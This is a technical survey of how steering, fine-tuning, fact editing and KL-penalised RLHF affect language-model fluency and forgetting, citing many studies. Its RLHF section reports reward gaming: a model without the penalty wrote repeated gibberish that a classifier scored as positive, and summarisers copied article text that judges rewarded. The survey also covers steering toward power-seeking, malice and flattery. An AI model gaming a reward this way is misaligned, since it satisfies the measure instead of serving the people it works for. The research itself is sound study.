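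Text that scores better on these measures can still be poor. Luo and colleagues gave the base model a cubic equation to solve while steering it towards "specific proper nouns and significant dates". The model failed to solve the equation with or without the correction. Without the correction, it listed pairs of numbers as if they were multiple-choice answers, and with the correction, it made up a history of a "supercomputer equation". Average fluency at these settings was 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it.

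The benefit grew as Luo and colleagues put more computation into training the GLP. Its training loss approached a floor of 0.52, and each 60-fold increase in computation halved the gap between the loss and that floor. They used the sentiment task in the smaller Llama model to test versions of the GLP from different stages of training, and the scores for both sentiment and fluency rose as the loss fell.

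These sentiment results cover only steering vectors at least as long as the average activation, because the correction helped most at those strengths. The correction helps less with mild edits, which is consistent with the geometry of the circle. The GLP also corrects only one layer and treats each token separately, so it cannot detect an activation that would be natural in another passage but makes no sense in the current one.

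### Steering along a fitted curve

Researchers can use a simpler approach when they already know how a concept is organised. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model with eight billion weights questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point per weekday, then drew a smooth curve (a spline) through the points. The weekdays form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Months also form a loop, while letters and ages form open curves.

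They fitted a second curve to the model's answers. When the right answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday, so these probabilities also form a loop. If the two curves share a geometry, days that are far apart along the first should be far apart along the second. For days of the week, the correlation between these distances was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when they used straight-line distances between activations instead of distances along the first curve.

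They then moved the model's activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from each answer to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Unrelated words also sometimes became more likely than any single day or month.

The circle helps explain the jumps. If seven weekdays were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre. It would be between 0.8 and 1.2 from every weekday, so it would not clearly represent any of them.

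To measure how unnatural the answers became, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the edited model's probabilities p with the closest point q on the curve of natural answers:

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pq)

Identical probabilities score 0. If the edited model gives two answers 50% each and the closest natural pattern is 90% and 10%, the score is about 0.11. The "energy" in the table is the sum of these scores along the path, and lower is more natural.

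| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight paths had 2.8 times the energy of curved ones on average.

The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a smooth sequence of natural answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the location of the activation curve. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. The match was similar for months and letters but weaker for ages, at 0.47. The link between natural activations and natural answers therefore holds in both directions, at least within the small set of dimensions they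 searched.

The approach also works for an arrangement that the model learns from the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues placed unrelated words on a five-by-five grid, showed the model a long random walk across it, and fitted a surface to the model's activations. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the model's predicted position along that axis and hardly affected the other. Straight paths through activation space again made the predicted position jump.

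This is some of the clearest evidence that leaving the natural surface causes unnatural behaviour. However, energy measures how closely the output resembles the model's usual answers, not quality. A model that splits its probability between Monday and Thursday scores badly even though either word would be grammatical. The tasks also have one-word answers in a known order, so they cannot show whether curved steering keeps a long passage fluent. Wurgaft and colleagues say that abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy still need testing.

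The curved path's advantage is also limited to intermediate points, because both paths end at the same average activation. Following the curve therefore doesn't help if the goal is only to make the model answer "Thursday". It would matter for stopping partway, for example to make a model slightly more formal, if formality has a similar geometry.

### Learning the curve without labels

Manifold steering requires a label for every answer and a decision about whether the answers form a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replaced both with a learned measure of distance. They trained a network to place two activations close together if the model gives similar answers from them, and far apart otherwise. They then searched for the shortest path between two activations under this measure. The method's name comes from Riemannian geometry, which studies spaces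 where the length of a step depends on its location.

The experiments used the same four tasks and the same kind of energy score. The table also gives the probability of the target answer at the end of each path, which was the same for the straight path and the labelled curve.

| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, labelled curve | Energy, learned path | Target probability, straight or labelled | Target probability, learned |
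|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

Both alternatives had 12 times as much energy as the learned path for weekdays and 2.4 times as much for months, but less for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the alternatives look natural on the two larger tasks because they barely steer the model. On ages, for instance, the learned path gave the target almost six times as much probability. The energy comparison therefore does not hold the steering effect equal across methods.

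The labelled curve was hardly better than the straight line in this experiment, and slightly worse for months and ages, so manifold steering's advantage replicated poorly. The reason is unclear, but both methods steered the model weakly. On the weekday task, fewer than 5% of the steps along either path made a weekday the model's most likely answer.

The weekday and month results also do not show that the learned geometry was responsible for the learned path's success. The straight and labelled paths changed only 64 directions of the activation, while the learned path replaced all 4,096 dimensions. When Oozeer and colleagues confined other learned paths to the 64 directions, none of the 22 versions they tried steered the model.

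The paper doesn't include a control that follows a straight path while also replacing all 4,096 dimensions, and leaves this for future work. For weekdays, the ideal geometry was computed directly from the model's later layers, and the resulting path differed from the learned one by only 0.2% of the distance between endpoints. But any two nearly straight paths would also agree this closely.

Raval and colleagues designed Curveball steering for behaviours that have no natural order. It maps activations to new coordinates built from powers and products of the old ones, in which a curve can become a straight line. For example, the curve y = x² becomes a straight line when y is plotted against x². The method takes a straight step in the new coordinates and maps the result back, which bends the step in the original space. It then restores the part of the activation that the mapping did not capture.

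On artificial data spread over spheres, Curveball stayed about three times closer to the surface than linear steering when curvature was high, and the two performed about equally when it was low. This is what the geometric argument predicts, but the researchers had built the curvature into the data.

Results in language models were mixed. In a Llama model with one billion weights, Curveball raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, while linear steering raised it by 16. Curveball raised corrigibility slightly less than linear steering did, by 17 points compared with 21. In Phi-3.5-mini, linear steering changed none of the four behaviours by more than 3 points, while Curveball raised corrigibility by 93. On a 100-point scale for rudeness in open-ended answers, linear steering raised the Llama model's score by 86 points and Curveball raised it by only 26, but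 in Phi Curveball had the larger effect, at 100 points compared with 61.

The main results measure only the intended behaviour, so they don't show whether Curveball kept the text fluent. Raval and colleagues also offer an explanation that depends less on staying on a surface. They grouped activations into clusters and found that the best steering direction differed between them. Curveball adjusts its direction and size to each activation, whereas a fixed vector makes the same change everywhere and so can't match the best direction for every cluster.

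### A filter inside the model

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* builds the protection into the model. Its ParityTransformer has a filter before each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The filter rewrites the activation as a few features from a fixed list and discards the rest. Steering may add components that natural activations lack, and the hope is that later filters will remove them before they do damage.

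*Scaling Interpretable Transformers* compares a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights to an ordinary transformer that predicts text about equally well. The researchers steered both towards 100 simple concepts, such as religion and war, using sparse-autoencoder features in the ordinary model. The ParityTransformer reached a peak concept score of about 0.23 out of 2, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model, both very low. It also lost fluency more slowly as steering got stronger. Training a ParityTransformer to a similar level of ability costs an estimated 8 to 14 times as much.

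The researchers steered the ParityTransformer with small pushes at many layers and the ordinary model with one larger push at its middle layer, because each approach worked best for its model. Yang and colleagues had found that PSR, a method with no such filter, lost much less fluency when it acted on every layer instead of one. Spreading out the edit could therefore explain some or all of the difference between the two models' results. The filters also act only on the inputs to the MLPs, so attention heads can still read unnatural components from the residual stream.

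### Does the correction only weaken the edit?

Among these methods, the GLP provides the best test of whether keeping edited activations on the natural geometry protects output quality, because Luo and colleagues measured fluency in open-ended text and drew full trade-off curves. One objection is that the correction protects fluency by undoing part of the edit.

The correction probably does undo part of the edit. To match the fluency of uncorrected steering, Luo and colleagues had to raise the steering strength from 2.0 to 3.0 for the evil persona and from 1.2 to 1.6 for positive sentiment, increases of 1.5 and 1.33 times. In the bell-curve example, the correction shrinks an edit to 71% of its size when s is 1, which a strength 1.41 times as high would offset.

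But weakening the edit alone would not have changed the trade-off curve. The correction improved the curve, so it must have removed more of what harms fluency than of what expresses the concept.

The correction also adds fresh noise at each token, which might itself explain the improvement by interrupting loops in the same way as picking tokens partly at random. But GLPs at different stages of training all used the same amount of noise, and the better-trained ones helped more, so what the GLP has learned about natural activations is the more likely cause. However, a poorly trained GLP also erases more information about the prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the correction doing less damage.

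It is less clear that the curved geometry matters, because Luo and colleagues compared the correction only with uncorrected steering. A much simpler method could use only the average and covariance of natural activations to shrink edits along directions in which those activations hardly vary. The GLP would do the same if activations followed a bell curve. If the simpler method worked equally well, the results would support staying close to natural activations but would not show that a diffusion model is needed. Luo and colleagues also don't report how far steered activations were from natural ones before and after the correction, so the experiment shows that the correction improves fluency for the same steering effect, but not how much of the improvement comes from reducing that distance.

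### Better steering without a constraint

Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS), which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector*, has no term that keeps activations natural. It trains a network v to move an activation h towards a concept c in several small steps:

h ← h + (T/N) v(h, t, c)

N is the number of steps (usually three), t is the progress so far, and T sets the overall strength. Because v depends on the current activation, the direction can change from step to step. The network can also use earlier tokens, so it can edit each token differently. If v were constant, the method would reduce to ordinary steering with strength T.

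Jin and colleagues trained the network on fluent answers that express a concept, rewarding edits that made those answers more probable. They tested it on AxBench with 100 concepts it had not seen in training. On the two-billion-weight Gemma model, its harmonic mean of the concept, instruction-following and fluency scores was 1.015 out of 2, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the nine-billion-weight model, it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091 for prompting. As they raised T in the larger model, the concept score increased while fluency and instruction following stayed high. Three other steering methods collapsed at high strength.

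The improvement depended partly on taking several steps. A version trained to take a single step scored 0.837 in the smaller model, still above prompting, and two steps were enough to reach 0.970. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in quite different directions from the later ones, so the path was curved. The edits also varied greatly between tokens. Their average cosine similarity was 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

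Steering can therefore work well without an explicit constraint, at least on this benchmark. FLAS might work simply because it adapts its edit to each token. Manifold steering, Curveball and the GLP also adapt their edits to the current activation, which could explain part of their advantage over fixed vectors.

FLAS could also be staying near natural activations without being explicitly trained to. Its training rewards edits that let the later layers produce fluent text, and those layers were trained on natural activations. The curved paths fit this explanation but don't confirm it, since a path can bend without following the natural surface. Jin and colleagues did not measure how far their edited activations were from natural ones.

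A constraint unrelated to the natural range can protect fluency. During training, Jin and colleagues penalised the network for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts. At T = 4, twice the highest strength used in training, the smaller model scored 0.85 out of 2 for fluency with this penalty and about 0.2 without it. The concept score was also higher with the penalty. Jin and colleagues think the penalty stops the network from settling on one direction for every concept.

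The GLP could help settle whether FLAS stays in distribution. Luo and colleagues suggest that it could detect unusual activations, because it should be worse at removing noise from those unlike its training data. If FLAS edits looked ordinary by this measure, FLAS's success would support the hypothesis. If they looked as unusual as edits made with a fixed vector that had the same effect, but produced much better text, that would count against distance from natural activations as the main cause of damage.

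## Fine-tuning and weight edits that stay close to the original model

Unlike steering, which can be switched off, fine-tuning and fact editing change a model permanently, so the damage they do is permanent too. A weight edit also moves activations, as the formula of Xu and colleagues shows, but researchers who study fine-tuning usually measure how far the model's predictions move. They judge quality mainly by how well the model keeps its earlier abilities. Losing those abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, as when a model learns chemistry and then fails programming tasks it used to solve. If the hypothesis holds for training, a model whose predictions stay close to the original's should forget less.

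### Why improbable text moves a model further

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a finished answer and makes each token in it more probable. The model gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, training pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1 and one with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, so text that the model rates as improbable tends to change it more.

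If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the updates cancel on average. Suppose it answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. Each sampled "yes" raises the score for "yes" by 0.2, and each sampled "no" lowers it by 0.8. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Discarding the wrong answers stops the updates from cancelling, so the model learns, but it starts by shifting probability among answers it already gives.

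In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems. They trained it separately on the dataset's reference answers, the model's rephrasings of those answers, and the model's own correct answers. They also trained it on the reference answers while ignoring every token the original model gave a probability below 40%, which removed about a quarter of the tokens. The table gives changes in test scores relative to the original model. The other tasks covered mathematics, science questions and database queries.

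| Training data | Average perplexity | Programming score | Other tasks | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% | 17.75 |
| Rephrased answers | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% | 7.31 |
| Model's own answers | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% | 6.53 |
| Reference answers, improbable tokens ignored | – | +3.2% | −0.2% | 0.55 |

Ignoring the improbable tokens during fine-tuning worked about as well as training on the model's own answers, which suggests that improbable tokens cause most of the forgetting. But ordinary fine-tuning also made the model worse at programming, so both methods were compared with a training run that had gone wrong. In a Gemma model with two billion weights, ignoring a random quarter of the tokens cut the drop in performance on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%. Ignoring the improbable quarter eliminated the drop, but most of the benefit didn't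 depend on which tokens the researchers ignored.

The size of the weight change alone cannot explain the results. When the researchers used standard regularization to hold the weight change to 0.54, the Llama model still lost 11.2% on other tasks.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far the model's predictions on the new task move from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Data that the model generates in its current state is called on-policy.

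They trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on whether an answer was right, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then compared the best combinations of new skill and retained ability. Reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost older abilities.

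Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers studied the cause of forgetting in a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different patterns of answers were equally good. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing. Changes in its activations accounted for 52% to 55%, and changes in its weights for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

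In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure without saying that it comes from the image classifier.

An example shows why reinforcement learning might stay closer to the original model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10%, and wrong answers the rest. Keeping only its correct answers leaves the first at 80% and the second at 20%, a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the original. If the model is instead trained on someone else's demonstrations that always use the second answer, it learns to give only that answer. It is also always right, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proved that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds, among models that are always right, the one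 closest to the starting model. Neural networks do not meet those conditions exactly.

The researchers also used the image classifier to compare methods at equal effect. They calculated which correct labels would change its predictions least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This classifier forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. The result supports the protection claim when "in distribution" refers to outputs, though only in a small network with ten possible answers.

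The evidence on activations is less consistent. In the classifier, the distance activations moved predicted forgetting poorly. But the researchers also compared how language models arrange random Wikipedia paragraphs relative to one another. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 for similarity to the original, while one trained on demonstrations scored 0.56. The relative positions of activations may matter more than the distance each one moves.

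### Where the relation weakens

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When they trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on a general-knowledge test, supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers raised its score on the test by 11.1 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the test score by 14.6 points without lowering the score on other tasks. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most settings, so the penalty does not explain the reduced forgetting.

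However, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across their models and tasks. A small Qwen model trained to follow instructions had a divergence of 47.8 and lost 6.2 points on other tasks, while the same model trained on its own answers to general-knowledge questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points.

That second case also complicates the idea that training data should resemble the model's own writing, because forgetting occurred even though all the data were correct answers sampled from the original model. Sampling new answers from the partly trained model at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting to little or none. A model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of its old answers soon differs from the model that wrote them, and the pushes no longer cancel.

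KL divergence on a new task is only an indirect measure of how well a model has kept its old abilities. Checking whether it can still program, for example, requires measuring how its predictions have changed on programming prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that divergence measured on an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Constraining divergence only on new data does not provide this guarantee unless the new data is similar enough to the old. Fine-tuning a model on chemistry could therefore barely change its chemistry answers but still make its code worse.

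Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained chat models on new documents and measured the loss of older skills. Greater KL divergence went with more forgetting when the documents were 5,000 invented news stories, but with less loss of instruction following when they were biomedical, with correlations of about −0.55 in both models they analysed. These correlations compare only a few training methods, so they are weak evidence that the relation truly reverses, but they do show that it is unreliable.

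Staying close to the original model did not reliably help either. The table shows results for a Qwen model with seven billion weights after training on the news stories. The last two rows show training with learning rates (which set the size of each training step) chosen to limit the loss of older skills.

| Training | New facts | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
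| Ordinary | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| On the model's own rephrasings | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| DiSC, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

The KL penalty recovered only a few points, and rephrasing the stories in the model's own words made instruction following slightly worse. Rephrasing did much more harm in a newer Qwen model, lowering its instruction-following score from 85.5 to 49.9, whereas ordinary training lowered it to 75.5. Text that resembles a model's own style can still be a poor substitute for the answers the model would give to users.

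Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that instruction following, mathematics and programming declined most during the new training. These skills had improved most when the developers turned the base models into chat models. Across tasks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was at least 0.83 in three of the four models. The newer Qwen model regained some reasoning ability that it had lost when it became a chat model. Forgetting thus looks partly like a return to an earlier, functional state of the model, unlike the incoherence that strong steering causes.

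In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on science questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model's predictions had a higher KL divergence from the original's than after fine-tuning alone, but the model retained more of its older abilities. It also retained more of the attention heads that the original model had used for the science task, 72.5% against 59.0% in one pair of runs. The experiment covered only one model and one new task, but it shows that higher KL divergence doesn't always mean more forgetting.

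### Learning from a better-informed copy

DiSC, the method of Padmanabhan and colleagues in the last row of the table, is a kind of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. DiSC cuts each document at several points. At each cut, a frozen copy of the original model reads all the earlier text and predicts the next sentence. The model in training predicts the same sentence without the earlier text, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. The targets are therefore predictions the original model makes when it has the right context, although the sentence comes from the document, so the data isn't on-policy. In the experiment, DiSC taught more facts than ordinary training, with about the same loss of older skills.

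This connects fine-tuning with prompting, which keeps every activation in its natural range. If a prompt already makes the model behave as intended, training can target the prompted model's predictions instead of text in someone else's style. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to demonstrations. Its method, SDFT, uses two copies of the model. The first copy sees a worked answer and is asked to write its own, while the second answers without that help. Training then moves the second copy's predictions towards the first copy's at each point in the answer the second copy wrote.

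On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the problems, and the copy given demonstrations solved all of them. That copy's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. SDFT therefore had a training target that was accurate and closer to the original than the fine-tuned model was. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that a model trained with SDFT learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill when it began learning the next.

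A similar method, SDPO, gives the informed copy feedback such as error messages. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, when a model trained on programming problems.

The advantage disappeared in a longer test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO learned faster at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. When SDPO kept updating the informed copy, scores fell to near zero after the third task.

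Both methods trained on the model's own answers, so on-policy data did not prevent the collapse. But SDPO moved the weights and responses further than GRPO did, which fits the idea that distance matters. Wang and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. SDPO trains on every token, so the model learns its teacher's odd patterns along with the useful ones, and those patterns pass back to the teacher when it is updated from the model. Updating the teacher only at intervals repaired much of the damage in a test limited to mathematics.

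Their results also show why a single distance may not predict what a model will forget. SDPO most harmed performance on tasks that were moderately similar to its training material. Performance usually improved on very similar tasks and was mostly unharmed on very different ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that moderately similar tasks are close enough for training to disturb them but too different to benefit from it.

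*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) protects old tasks more directly. The method has the model answer some old prompts again, keeps the good answers, and mixes them into the new training data. Replaying the model's poor answers worked worse than replaying the original training examples. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from on-policy data, not from answer quality alone. But the poor answers were also on-policy, so the comparison seems to show at least as clearly that quality matters.

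### Gentler training as an alternative explanation

Much of the apparent advantage of on-policy training may come from badly tuned comparisons. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of these experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In a tool-use test from the SDFT experiments, gentler supervised fine-tuning scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of the model's other abilities. In the Llama experiment where Chen and colleagues had seen a loss of 38.5 points, supervised fine-tuning with different settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting.

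Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training a model on its own old answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task. Whether gentler training is enough may therefore depend on the task. Joshi and colleagues found a similar limit when they tuned each method for the best combination of learning and retention.

| New task | Ordinary: gain / loss | SDFT: gain / loss |
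|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

For chemistry, the methods performed similarly. For the bar exam, models trained with SDFT learned more and forgot less than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points on older abilities, SDFT produced a gain of 18.5 points on the bar exam, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, although it too caused a great deal of forgetting at high rates.

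These results weaken the case that training data must come from the model itself. We can conclude less from them about KL divergence, because gentler training probably also keeps predictions closer to the original. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the distance the weights moved nor the training loss distinguished runs with forgetting from runs without it. Most of the lost ability was in tasks that require writing, such as code, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Testing an edit only with multiple-choice questions could therefore make it look safer than it is.

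### Editing one fact after another

Fact editing makes a much smaller change. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat an MLP weight matrix W as a store of associations. The matrix maps an activation k, called a key, to a value Wk, which later layers use to recall the fact. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the editor calculates a change Δ to W so that the tower's key produces a value that leads the model to output "Rome".

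A single edit may do little harm, but the changes add up. The sum of a thousand equal-sized edits is about 32 times as large as one edit if they point in unrelated directions, and a thousand times as large if they all point the same way. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues reported that repeated editing makes the edited matrix grow disproportionately, and that the edited layers then contribute far more to the model's output than before. Since each layer adds its result to the residual stream, oversized values can push activations out of their natural range even on prompts unrelated to the edited facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) summarises the research as showing that edits applied in sequence gradually damage unrelated knowledge and general language ability.

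*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this with a constraint on activations. Let the columns of K₀ be keys for knowledge the edit should preserve. The method multiplies every edit by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the edited layer gives exactly the same output for every preserved key. The edit can only use directions that none of those keys occupy, which together form the null space. On the preserved inputs, activations stay in distribution in the strictest sense because they don't change at all. The formula places no such limit on inputs about the edited fact.

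Protecting the preserved keys requires a larger weight change when a new key resembles them. Suppose the preserved keys all lie along the first of two axes, so that P keeps only the second coordinate. An edit for the key (0.6, 0.8) can use the 0.8, and needs a weight change of 1.25 to alter the output by 1. For the key (1, 0.05), only 0.05 remains, so the same alteration needs a weight change of 20. Such a large change is harmless for the preserved keys but could badly disrupt any other input with a substantial second coordinate.

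Real keys also vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so a useful null space has to include directions with small but nonzero variation. The *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the method calculates this space once, from a fixed sample of preserved knowledge. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that knowledge missing from the sample will be preserved.

*BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit changed the output for preserved keys as edits accumulated in a Llama model with eight billion weights. In theory, the change should have been zero, but it grew with the number of edits and was often larger than under MEMIT, which has no null-space constraint. The researchers attribute this to AlphaEdit's null space being approximate. Each edit adds a small error, and they use the accumulated error to explain why models still break down after long series of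 edits. Newer methods, including BetaEdit, try to correct the error or update the null space during editing.

This is a failure to satisfy the constraint, so it doesn't refute the idea that unchanged activations protect unrelated knowledge. That idea is almost certainly true for the layer in question, because later layers receive the same input from it when its outputs are identical. The practical difficulty is that a sample of keys has to represent everything the model might be asked.

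An edit can also fail without obvious damage to the text. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that many earlier tests gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it generated the rest, and stopped it at the correct length. When models had to answer ordinary questions without this help, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. A model might name the right city and then add something false, which the earlier tests would have missed because they cut the answer off. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the editing methods failed almost completely.

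### A vector that is present only during training

Preventative steering adds a steering vector to the model during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), where they built vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Fine-tuning on flawed data can strengthen these traits, and adding a trait's vector during training is meant to prevent this. Another remedy is to subtract the vector whenever the fine-tuned model runs.

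Steering a model along a malice vector during fine-tuning can prevent it from learning malice, because the steering supplies a shift that the weights would otherwise learn. Suppose the training data would move activations by 5 units along the vector. If steering supplies all 5, the weights don't need to learn any of the shift, and removing the vector leaves the model where it started. If steering supplies only 3, the weights learn the other 2. If it supplies 7, they may learn −2 to compensate. The cancellation may be less exact in practice, because weights can also learn a trait through other directions.

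Steering the finished model and preventative steering both reduced the unwanted traits. Steering the finished model lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while preventative steering caused little or no loss.

This result does not contradict the harm claim, even though the model was trained with shifted activations and kept its abilities. The claim concerns the text a model produces while its activations are unusual, and preventative steering ends before anyone uses the model. Training also lets the weights adapt to the shift, which steering a finished model does not. Removing the vector after training changes the activations again, so the final model runs in different conditions from those of its fine-tuning. The fact that it still works suggests the weights had not come to depend on the vector.

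The result fits the protection claim better, because the finished model needs no steering at any token. However, preventative steering may preserve ability because the model learns less from the flawed data, much as it would with a lower learning rate. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to compare finished models with equally weak traits and equal gains from the training data, and measure how far each model's activations are from the original model's natural range.

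## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model

Choosing the training data or lowering the learning rate keeps a model close to its original only indirectly. Developers can also penalise the distance itself, most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If π₀ is the original model, π the model in training and r(y) the score of an answer y, training maximises

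average r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away. The software does this by subtracting β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each answer's score, so an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model loses 2.3β. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually spread this charge over the answer's tokens and add the reward model's score at the end.

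### Why researchers added the penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used the penalty when training GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The reward model was trained on the original model's text, so its scores might be wrong for very different text. The people comparing continuations judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

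They trained a model without the penalty, rewarding it for text that a classifier rated as a positive review. Whatever the prompt, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable text, only made the gibberish more varied, so the model needed something else to keep it near natural language. However, this doesn't compare models with and without the penalty at the same classifier score, because the penalty also keeps a model from reaching such extreme scores.

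With β adjusted to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms), human judges preferred the penalised model's cheerful continuations to the original's 88% of the time. But the penalty could not correct errors in the judges' preferences. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles, the models copied 98% of their sentences from the article. Judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate and is easy to check. The copied sentences were fluent, so they did not look out of distribution.

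### What the penalised model converges to

If training worked perfectly, it would produce the model

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the cheerful answer and 0 for the plain one. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best model gives the cheerful answer 23% of the time. This rises to 86% at β = 0.25 and to 100% without a penalty.

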